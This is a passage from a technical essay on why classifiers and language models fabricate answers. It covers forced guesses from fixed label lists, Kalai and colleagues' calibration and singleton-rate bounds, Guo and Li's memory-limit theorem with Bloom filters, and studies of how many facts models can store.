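More than half of the 655 images show a close relative of the original label, such as a different breed, and human checkers had once accepted every image as belonging to the list. Detectors do much better on easier images. For one of the strongest classifiers, the best detector wrongly accepted 65% of these images, compared with 48% of the hardest older test set and only 1.2% of a set of plant photographs. A good detector would therefore probably flag the toaster but might well miss a wolf.

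Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which compare an image with written labels, so labels are easy to add. They had a language model write about 19,600 extra labels for things similar to the 1,000 classes, and treated an image as an outsider if it matched the extra labels well enough. For the best model, this cut the share of outsiders it accepted from 71.8% to 51.3%. When they instead supplied the 522 correct names of the outsiders, the share fell to 6%. Nobody could use that version in practice, because it requires knowing the answers beforehand, but it shows that the model could tell most of the images apart once it had the right names, so the short list of labels was part of the problem.

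A language model told to choose from a list can still give an answer that is not on it. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave four models from 2024 and 2025 the full list of ImageNet labels and told them to pick one. The models answered with something else for 0.9% to 26.8% of images, and for 2.5% to 42.5% of images that no label on the list fitted. Some of these answers, which researchers often call hallucinations, may describe the picture better than any permitted label. In one example, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not on the list, for a bird whose reference label was "albatross".

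### The birthday classifier

Suppose the classifier that returned 3 August for Ana Duarte's birthday has 365 labels, one for each date except 29 February, and no label for "unknown". Suppose also that it was trained on the names and birthdays of 100,000 people, not including Duarte, and that names are unrelated to birthdays. It will still return a date for her, perhaps 3 August because several other Duartes in the data were born around then.

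Unless this answer happens to be right, it is a fabrication by the definition used for language models, even though the classifier chose it from a short, fixed list of labels. Lossy memory can't explain this answer, because the classifier could have learned all 100,000 training birthdays perfectly and still given it. The classifier has no evidence about Duarte and no way to report that.

Adding a 366th label, "unknown", would not be enough. No training name has "unknown" as its correct answer, so training would push the probability of that label towards zero. Developers would have to add training names labelled "unknown", and the classifier would have to generalise from those to every other unfamiliar name. A reject option, which withholds an answer when the top probability is low, fails if the classifier is confident about an unfamiliar name. Boult argues in *Learning and the Unknown* that,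 for classifiers in general, neither a catch-all class nor rejecting uncertain inputs is sufficient, because an unknown input need not look uncertain to the system.

An experiment in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) suggests that the birthday classifier would be more confident than the pattern described by Kang and colleagues implies. Under that pattern, every date would get a probability close to 1/365, or 0.27%, and 3 August would be barely ahead. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small language model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a random birth date and five other attributes from fixed lists, such as 800 cities and 500 companies. They then tested the model on 16,000 people it had never seen.

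Their measure was the average of −log p for the correct value, which rises sharply when a system is confident in a wrong answer. For birthdays, a system that ignores names and gives every date a probability of 1/365 scores log 365, or 5.90. A system that puts 50% on one date and spreads the rest evenly, but is no more accurate than chance, averages 6.57, which is worse. Zucchet and colleagues found that the model likewise did worse on unseen people than the base rates would have done. This overconfidence appeared as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had seen, so its probabilities gave some warning. It was not strictly a classifier, because it could in principle write any text, but it was overconfident on questions whose possible answers all came from fixed lists.

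### Is a forced guess a fabrication?

One objection is that a wrong label is merely an error. Users know that the system had to pick a label, so they learn from "3 August" only that this date scored higher than the other 364, which is true. People don't accuse a student who guesses on a multiple-choice test of making things up.

This defence is right for some uses. A reader who sees "3 August, 0.4%" gets a hedged guess rather than a fabrication. But the defence works only if the probabilities are low and users see them. Someone who sees "cat, 98%" has no hint that the system lacked a suitable label. Software may also copy "3 August" into Duarte's record without the probability. A database will then return the date with source-relative correctness, and its users will not know that it came from a classifier that had to pick a date.

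The objection is also too broad, because it applies equally to language models. After the words "Ana Duarte was born on", a base model has to produce some token, and an informed user knows that it will produce a likely one. If knowing this turns a fabrication into an ordinary error, then language models don't fabricate birthdays either, and there is no fabrication left for the argument from openness to explain. People may well read a fluent sentence as testimony and a label as the result of sorting, but that difference is in how they interpret the output and doesn't depend on the size of the output space.

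### Wrong books and invented books

Suppose the list instead contains the titles of a million real books, and the classifier maps authors to titles. For an author it has never seen, such as Duarte, it might return George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. That answer is as baseless as the birthday, but the classifier cannot produce a title that no book has. A fixed list rules out invented entities as long as every entry is real. A language model can misattribute a real book or invent one.

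This protection weakens when a system combines several choices. If one classifier picks an author, another a title and a third a year, all from lists of real entries, the result can be a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Zucchet and colleagues created the invented people in their experiment this way. Lists of 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames gave 810 million possible full names, and because they drew the day and month of birth separately, someone could be born on 31 February. Language models also choose from a fixed list at each step. The model in that experiment had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its output was open-ended only because it could string them together.

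Choosing a single label from a list also prevents a classifier from making kinds of claims that nobody foresaw. The birthday classifier can't add that Duarte was a twin or that a court convicted her of fraud. Its designers can inspect all 365 labels before anyone uses the system, but they can't inspect every claim it might make, because a claim consists of a name and a date, and users can enter any name. The classifier can assign any date on the list, with high confidence, to a person about whom it has no information.

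## Why generating a true answer is harder than recognising one

The birthday classifier can fabricate with only 365 possible answers, so fabrication does not require an open output space. A larger output space might still make it more common. Kalai and colleagues (2025) offer a way to work out by how much, with a lower bound on a base model's error rate that depends on the number of possible wrong answers.

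The bound comes from comparing two tasks. Suppose someone who knows nothing about Ana Duarte hears a date and has to judge whether it is her birthday. If half of the suggested dates are right, a guess is wrong half the time. But if the same person has to name the date, a guess among 365 dates is wrong 99.7% of the time.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into a valid set V and an error set E. For Duarte's birthday, V contains "14 May" and can also contain "I don't know", while E contains the 364 wrong dates. They assume that the training text comes from a distribution p that never produces an error, so every error the model makes is a fabrication with no support in its training text. Real training text contains falsehoods, which would probably raise the error rate further.

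The model's error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

err = p̂(E)

Is-It-Valid is a classification task built from the same two sets. Half of the test texts come from p, and their correct label is "valid". The other half are random draws from E, with every error equally likely, and their correct label is "error". Nobody has to train a separate classifier, because the language model can do the labelling. A text x counts as valid if

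p̂(x) > 1/|E|

where |E| is the number of errors. A random draw from E produces any particular error with probability 1/|E|. The rule therefore accepts a text if the model is more likely to write it than a random draw is to produce a given error. The share of test texts that get the wrong label is the misclassification rate, err_iiv.

### Theorem 1

The main theorem links the two rates:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

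A model that cannot tell valid texts from errors mislabels about half of them, so 2 · err_iiv is about 1 and the model will nearly always be wrong when it generates text, provided that the other two terms are small. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of texts above the threshold, then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

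which is the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution. Anyone with access to the model and its training text can estimate δ by comparing samples from both.

The table applies the theorem to three models whose only task is to give Duarte's birthday, with 14 May as the only valid answer.

| Model | 2 · err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on error | Actual error |
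|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 1 | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Always answers 14 May | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always answers 3 August | 1.003 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its probability evenly, but it is useless for the model that always answers 3 August, because that model is badly calibrated.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold appears in the Is-It-Valid test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Such errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to its misclassification rate.

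Below the threshold, the mislabelled texts are the valid ones. Let B be the set of all texts below the threshold. Since p produces only valid texts, p(B) is twice the share of the test that these mislabelled texts make up. The model's own probability for B differs from p(B) by at most δ. Valid texts account for little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The model therefore generates errors in B with probability at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding this bound to the one for texts above the threshold gives the theorem.

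A version with prompts works the same way, but replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

### Why training leads to calibration

The theorem restricts only models with a small δ, so it matters whether real models have one. The training loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts from p. Suppose a model gives the texts above the threshold 70% of its probability, while the training distribution gives them 80%. Multiplying the probabilities of those texts by a factor slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, at a factor of 1. A model that can make this adjustment and has reached a minimum of the loss must therefore have δ = 0.

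This is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold and even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it. Some direct evidence also comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which showed that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

The loss in this argument is an average over every text the training distribution could produce, including texts the model has never seen. A model that only repeated its training texts would make no errors, but its loss would be infinite because it would give new texts a probability of zero. A good predictor therefore has to give some probability to statements it has not seen. The proof does not assume that the model writes one token at a time, so the same bound would apply to a system that produced whole documents at once.

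### Arbitrary facts and singletons

Theorem 1 does not specify which facts a model will fail to recognise. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) had earlier distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A learner can use the rules of arithmetic to work out a systematic fact, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, even if that pair of numbers is new to it. It has no such rule for working out an arbitrary fact, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

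Kalai and colleagues represent arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, as questions whose correct answers are random. Each question c has a set of possible answers R_c, each equally likely to be the correct one. The correct answer is independent of the answers to all other questions, so learning some people's birthdays doesn't help predict anyone else's. The training text gives the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" otherwise.

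The missing mass is the probability that the next example from the training distribution is one that the training text did not contain. How often a model will meet an unfamiliar fact depends on it. I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose there are ten birthday notices, five for Albert Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two surveyors. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of notices whose subject appears exactly once, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. This works because, if you take one notice out and compare it with the other nine, its subject is new only if that person appears nowhere else.

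The singleton rate, sr, applies this to training text. It is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Two of the four people in the pile are singletons, but the pile contains ten examples, so the singleton rate is 20%.

Kalai and Vempala call this statistic the monofact rate. They used it in the first version of the bound, which did not account for prompts or "I don't know" answers. They point out that collecting more text may not lower the rate much, because in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

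### How much the number of answers matters

For arbitrary facts, Theorem 2 gives a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with N allows for chance variation in the training sample. Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate, again with a probability of at least 99%, satisfies

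err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

If 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons, δ = 0 and each question has 364 wrong dates, the lower bound is about 18%. This is 20% minus about 0.5 points for the number of wrong answers and about 1.5 points for chance variation. The next table gives the bound for other numbers of wrong answers.

| Wrong answers per question | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the model described |
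|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10.1% |
| 10 | None | 18.3% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 999,999 | 18.5% | 20.1% |

With only one wrong answer, the lower bound does not guarantee any errors. The threshold 1/|E| equals 1, and no probability can exceed 1, so every model has δ = 0, including one that always says "I don't know" and never makes an error.

The upper bound shows more clearly what causes the errors. The model behind it remembers every answer in its training text perfectly. For any other question, it says "I don't know" as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. If all questions have the same number of options |R| and the same α, its error rate is

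err = (share of questions with unseen answers) × α × (1 − 1/|R|)

The last factor is the chance that a random guess is wrong. It rises from 50% with two options to 99.7% with 365 dates. Going from 365 dates to a million book titles adds less than 0.3 percentage points. But in this model, more options raise the error rate only when some answers are missing from the training text. If the text contained every answer, the share of unseen answers would be zero, and so would the error rate.

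The factor α is also necessary. A model that declined every unfamiliar question would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated, because text about a person's birthday usually gives a date. Training on prediction pushes the model to give one about as often as the text does.

### Multiple choice without "I don't know"

Theorem 3 covers questions with C options, exactly one of which is valid, and no way to abstain:

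err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve on Is-It-Valid, using any threshold. The multiplier is 1 for two options, 1.5 for four and 1.99 for 365. It stays below 2, so for a given opt, adding options can at most double the bound. If the models cannot distinguish right answers from wrong at all, opt is 1/2 and the bound becomes 1 − 1/C, the error rate of random guessing. If opt is zero, the bound is zero for any number of options.

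The theorem has no calibration term, because its proof uses a random threshold between 0 and 1. A response to which the model gives probability q then passes with probability q. The threshold rejects the correct answer with probability err, and accepts a randomly chosen wrong answer with an average probability of at most err/(C − 1). Each case makes up half of the test, so the average misclassification rate is at most

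½ · err · (1 + 1/(C − 1)) = ½ · err · C/(C − 1)

At least one threshold must do as well as this average, which gives the theorem after rearranging.

Kalai and colleagues apply it to a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model cannot tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time. These errors come from the model's design rather than missing data, since they would occur even if its training text contained both sentences.

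Counting letters causes a similar problem for newer models. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Testing the singleton rate

In a talk, Vempala introduced Kalai and colleagues' work as "entirely theoretical". In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested how singletons, calibration and errors are related in small models. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate by changing how often records were repeated, while keeping the amount of training data fixed.

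As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the error rate to stay so far below the singleton rate without violating the bound. Every name and title in the output came from the training records, so the false records were new combinations of real entries.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four larger models, from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on 10,000 invented biographies. In the smallest model, fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements and faster learning. These results support the predicted relationship, but they do not show that missing knowledge is the only cause. With a fixed number of training examples, a lower singleton rate usually means fewer distinct facts, each repeated more often, which also makes them easier to memorise.

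They also tested whether making a model less calibrated would reduce its errors. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, which made the smallest model overconfident about those examples. Its rate of false statements fell by about 40%, although its accuracy at completing prompts stopped improving. In the two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training made false statements more common, while repeating them early reduced false statements by 8–10%. Miscalibration is therefore not a reliable remedy, which is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but not necessarily the actual one.

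### New statements that are true

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration altogether. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. Let K be the maximum number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen statements. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, the expected error rate is at least

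(innovation rate) × (1 − K/|U|)

When false statements far outnumber true ones, nearly every new statement a model generates is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. In this framework, a model can rule out errors only by never going beyond its training data. A database query without negation meets this condition.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely matched the share that judges rejected. But the judges only had to decide whether a text could be a review, so a fluent review containing a false claim would have passed, and the experiment gives little evidence about factual errors.

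The premise that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true comes from Kalai and Vempala. It is reasonable for birthdays, but it ignores inference, which can show that some unseen statements are true. For example, the expert system inferred a range for Duarte's birth date that was both new and true.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) points out that the premise would leave language models almost no chance of making a discovery. The paper replaces it with a set of candidate statements that existing data makes plausible but does not settle. If each candidate has a probability of truth between α and β (a different α from the answering rate above), the expected ratio of discoveries to false candidates lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). On average, candidates with a 50% chance of being true yield one discovery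 for each false candidate, and those with a 10% chance yield one for every nine.

In one test, researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. The test answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more singletons consistently made more correct discoveries. There are far more possible DNA sequences than possible birthdays, but the models could still find correct ones because the subject has patterns to learn. So a large output space does not by itself make new statements false.

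### Random errors and fixed wording

One objection to Theorem 1 is that Is-It-Valid uses random errors, many of which are easy to reject. Suppose a model has learned that Duarte was born in spring and gives equal probability to all 92 dates from March to May. When it generates a birthday, it is wrong 98.9% of the time. But it correctly rejects every date in the other three seasons, so its misclassification rate is low, and the theorem guarantees only that its generative error rate is at least 24.7%.

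The bound is still correct, and a different choice of E makes it much stronger. Kalai and colleagues show that the theorem also holds if some false texts are left out of the Is-It-Valid test but still count towards the model's error rate. They introduce this exclusion to deal with nonsense, but the proof works for any false text. If the test uses only the 91 wrong dates in spring, the lower bound rises to 98.9%. A test with uniform errors can therefore give a weak bound even when the model doesn't know the answer, and using harder errors can strengthen it.

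Theorem 2 also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact, as when a question asks for a date in the format DD-MM. Ordinary language allows many wordings of the same fact. If every date had ten wordings, there would be ten times as many valid answers and ten times as many wrong ones, so their ratio would not change. Kalai and colleagues expect multiple wordings to cause more errors, but they do not prove it.

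Free text also allows safe, vague answers that the 365-label classifier lacks. "In spring" is true of Duarte, and "I don't know" counts as valid for anyone. Many such answers would increase |V| and weaken the bound.

Open-ended generation also allows longer answers, which have more room for error. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. If each claim had an independent 20% chance of being false, a biography with ten claims would have an 89% chance of containing a falsehood. The calculation for single birthdays leaves out this effect, which comes from the number of claims rather than the number of options for each claim.

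### Which systems the bound covers

Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. The system with stored answers and a calculator can be error-free despite the bound because it is miscalibrated. It outputs "I don't know" where ordinary text would give an answer. In the example with 20% singletons and 364 wrong dates, an error-free model would need a miscalibration, δ, of at least 18%.

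In the 2026 version of their analysis, Kalai and colleagues write that a model that does not hallucinate should be "poorly calibrated" in this sense. Theorem 2 therefore also has little bearing on an assistant whose post-training has changed its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem explains where fabrication starts, and they attribute the persistence of fabrication after post-training to grading that rewards guessing.

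Missing knowledge does not explain all the errors of post-trained models either. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models had given substantial probability to the correct concept in 16% to 47% of their hallucinations. The share increased with model size. The study attributes these errors to instruction tuning, a type of post-training that concentrates probability on fewer answers.

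Even for base models, the singleton rate does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, because authors list them on web pages and CVs and other publications cite them. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, so Theorem 2 gives no reason to expect models to invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the way models represent information may be the cause, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles compiled from the same training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to store much more than titles.

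## Fabrication when every fact is known but memory is limited

If a training text answers every question many times, the calibration-based bound no longer predicts any errors, but limited memory can still cause them. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) assume a finite set of possible statements, training data that contains every true one and no errors, and a system that is free to reject any statement. They show that the system still fabricates because its memory is too small to store the facts exactly. The closed-world assumption holds here because the data is complete.

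### Membership testing and Bloom filters

Guo and Li treat factual judgement as membership testing. Of u plausible statements, n are facts. The system receives the facts, stores some memory of them, and then scores any given statement between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. A false statement with a high score counts as a hallucination.

A database solves this problem by storing a list of the facts. The memory it needs depends on the size of the universe, u, because the database has to distinguish its set of n facts from every other possible set of that size. When n is much smaller than u, this takes about log₂(u/n) + 1.44 bits per fact.

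A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, saves memory by allowing some errors. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. Hash functions, which turn any text into random-looking but repeatable numbers, assign each fact several positions in the row, and the filter sets those positions to 1. It later accepts a statement if all the positions assigned to that statement hold a 1, and rejects it otherwise. Every fact passes this test, so rejections are always correct, but a false statement also passes if other facts have set all its positions to 1. The filter stores nothing that distinguishes these mistakes from correct acceptances.

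### How much memory a fact needs

Guo and Li's main theorem gives the least memory that any such system can use. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores for facts and μ_N the distribution for non-facts. As facts become a vanishing share of the universe, the minimum number of bits per fact approaches

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the first distribution differs from the second. If the two are identical, the system needs no memory, but its scores are useless. If it accepts every fact and a share q of the non-facts, the sum has a single term and

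bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 2 bits per fact, the system accepts a quarter of all false statements. Each additional bit halves that share, so with 8 bits it accepts 1 in 256.

The formula can be derived from a long numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts a share q of all statements. A rule accepts all n facts by luck with probability qⁿ, so finding one that does takes a search of about 1/qⁿ rules. The system then only has to remember that rule's number, which takes n log₂(1/q) bits. Guo and Li prove that no scheme can do better when facts are sparse, and they describe a filter that reaches this minimum but is too slow for practical use. A standard Bloom filter needs about 44% more memory than the minimum.

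### Why some false statements score as high as facts

Scores seem to offer a way out. The system could give doubtful statements middling scores, and users could ignore everything below a threshold. Guo and Li show that this fails for a system that makes the best use of its memory under log-loss, the kind of loss that language models minimise in training. The loss is −ln x for a fact with score x, and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. Let ε_K and ε_N be the average losses on facts and non-facts. In the only optimal solution, every fact gets the score

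x* = exp(−ε_K)

and non-facts get 0, except for a share

q = ε_N / (−ln(1 − x*))

which also get x*. The memory needed is again log₂(1/q) bits per fact. A threshold below x* lets these non-facts through with the facts, and a threshold above x* rejects all the facts too.

Forgetting a few facts would not help, because a forgotten fact would have to share its score with most of the non-facts. A score of 0 would make the loss on that fact infinite, and a higher score would add a small loss on nearly every non-fact.

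The best score, x*, depends on how training weights facts and non-facts. If the two groups count equally, x* is 1/(1 + q), or 99.6% at 8 bits per fact. If every statement in a huge universe counted equally, non-facts would dominate the average, and x* would be close to 0 for both the facts and the accepted non-facts. The weighting therefore affects how high the scores are, but facts and accepted non-facts still overlap.

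A system that only accepts or rejects can exchange one kind of error for the other. If it rejects a share ε of the facts, the minimum number of bits per fact is

(1 − ε) log₂((1 − ε)/q) + ε log₂(ε/(1 − q))

At 8 bits per fact, rejecting half of the facts lowers q from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 262,000. Guo and Li point out that the same limit applies to any check that ends by comparing a score with a threshold, including one with several stages of verification. Without more memory, a stricter threshold reduces fabrication only by rejecting more facts.

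### Ten thousand ID numbers

The size of the universe matters once a system has to produce statements as well as judge them, even though it does not appear in the formula for q. The following example is original arithmetic based on the formula, not a result from Guo and Li's paper.

Suppose an office has issued 10,000 ID numbers, and a hash-based filter records them using 8 bits each. The filter accepts all 10,000, plus 1 in 256 of the numbers that were never issued, however many of those there are. A generator draws at random from all the numbers the filter accepts.

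| Possible IDs | False IDs accepted | Share of output that is false | Bits per ID for exact storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,867 | 28% | 8.1 |
| 1 billion | 3.9 million | 99.7% | 18.1 |
| 10 trillion (10¹³) | 39 billion | Over 99.999% | 31.3 |

The true IDs and the memory are the same in every row, but the output goes from mostly true to almost entirely false. An exact store would produce no false IDs in any of these universes, although it needs about 3.3 more bits per ID each time the number of possible IDs grows tenfold. Lossy memory and a large output space act together because the number of false IDs the filter accepts is q times the number that exist. If q is zero, the filter accepts no false IDs, however large the output space is.

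In the universe of one million, the 28% is due more to the filter's design than to a shortage of memory. Exact storage there takes only 8.1 bits per ID, and an optimal 8-bit store that accounted for the universe's size would produce about 1% false output.

In the universe of 10 trillion, the same 80,000 bits could instead store about 2,400 of the IDs exactly. A system that did this and rejected everything else would never produce a false ID, but it would lose three-quarters of the true ones. The percentages in the table are not predictions about chatbots, because a real language model does not draw uniformly from everything it would accept.

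A reliable "not found" signal takes up memory. A compact table that does not store names can return the right birthday for everyone it covers with about 8.5 bits per person, enough to choose among 365 dates. For anyone else, it returns an arbitrary date. Recognising unfamiliar names also requires a filter, and even with 10 more bits per person, 1 unfamiliar name in 1,024 would still get a birthday.

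### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts. Each training step included all of these strings and an equal number of new random strings to reject. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. When the facts' scores clustered at a high value, some non-facts scored equally high, as the theorem predicts. The divergence between the two score distributions, measured in bits per fact, was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the networks reached.

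When training gave more weight to facts, the networks missed fewer of them but accepted many more false strings. They also needed less information per fact to reach the resulting losses, so Guo and Li advise developers to emphasise rejecting false statements. Memory was very tight in these experiments. In one run the theoretical minimum was 1.6 bits per fact, which by the formula means accepting about a third of all false strings.

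They then used Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text. They froze those parameters and trained a small add-on to recognise 10,000 facts. The facts were either random 13-digit IDs, out of 10 trillion possible, or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, with similar results for IDs and ISBNs. The model's earlier training made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

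The networks in these experiments scored strings but did not write text. Guo and Li also trained them explicitly to reject false strings, which training on next-token prediction does not do. The results are good evidence about recognition, but they apply to generated text only to the extent that what a model writes depends on similar internal judgements.

### Random and sparse facts

The theorem covers facts that nothing else helps to predict. Facts that follow patterns take less memory to store. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest network that could memorise a given set of invented facts. Smaller networks were enough if relations worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does, or if some facts followed from two others, as when a mother's parent is a grandparent.

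ISBNs have patterns too, but the false ISBNs in Guo and Li's experiment had real prefixes and valid check digits, which made them harder to distinguish from real ones. Guo and Li expect their result to matter most for details such as legal cases and bibliographic entries, so it could help explain invented references, which the singleton rate does not explain.

The theorem also assumes that facts are sparse. To test this, Guo and Li varied the share of strings in the universe that were true. When 0.3% or 3% of strings were true, the networks were 12% to 20% above the minimum, and when 30% were true, they were 40% to 45% above it. Many real questions, such as those about birthdays, are well within the sparse range.

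### Whether larger models have enough memory

Researchers measure a model's capacity by training it on data containing a known amount of information. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is compressed to 8 bits of memory. By its estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

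Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings until they could memorise no more, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower figure of 0.78 to 0.83 bits for models that memorised random labels. Some of the variation may come from training. Basareh and colleagues note that the estimate of 2 bits applies when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and falls to 1 bit when it appears 100 times.

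Basareh and colleagues found that capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter when every parameter was counted, so storing more facts took proportionally more parameters. The width of the smallest sufficient network grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts over the range they tested, up to 49,920 facts. But each new entity needed its own row in the network's table of tokens, and at 49,920 facts this table held 99% of all parameters.

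A model's theoretical capacity may not all be available for a particular set of facts. At 2 bits per parameter, about 157,000 parameters could store the 10,000 IDs exactly. The larger add-on in Guo and Li's experiment had 208,896 parameters but stored only about 0.17 bits in each. Guo and Li attribute this to the limited ways such an add-on can change a frozen model.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a similar gap in models that they trained from scratch. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies, each with five attributes, into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. A lack of total capacity cannot explain this, because even at a generous 100 bits per biography the facts would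 take up 32 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could store 140 million.

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, because a model's limited capacity goes to whatever lowers the average loss most. Learning web text lowers it more until the biographies are common enough. The change can be abrupt. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with a larger set of biographies, had almost no accuracy when they made up 30% of the text and about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Rare facts in real training text also compete with grammar, common knowledge and reasoning, so a model can fail to store them long before its memory is full.

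Larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy rises slowly with size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size. On the most obscure tier, the strongest models answered only about 22% to 28% of questions correctly, and Li suspects some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

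Refusals also lower accuracy, so low accuracy does not necessarily mean fabrication. But for questions about when an institution or place was founded, the rate of wrong answers reached 37% to 47%, compared with less than 1% for questions about capitals. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that capacity grows in proportion to model size. Its estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters may be too high because, according to Basareh and colleagues, its training runs were too short for models to reach their full capacity.

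Models can also fail to recall facts they have encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that reversed the direction of the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Across the models tested, such reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

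These results do not contradict Guo and Li's theorem, because their optimal system also recalls every fact, and its only errors are accepting false statements. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so its facts should be easier to store than those in Li's most obscure tier. But when a model has stored a fact and cannot retrieve it, lack of memory is not the cause of the error, and adding parameters may not fix it.

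## Do infinite outputs or a changing world make fabrication inevitable?

More data and larger models would reduce the fabrication that comes from missing facts and limited memory. Some researchers argue that no amount of data or model size could eliminate it, because there are infinitely many possible questions or because the world keeps changing. Most of these arguments would apply equally to a system that can only answer "yes" or "no", so they are weaker evidence than they seem that open-ended output causes fabrication.

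### A truth chosen to contradict the models

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program can work out its output for any input. They represent the truth as another computable function, which gives the one correct output for each input. The model can train on any finite number of correct examples. By their definition, it hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

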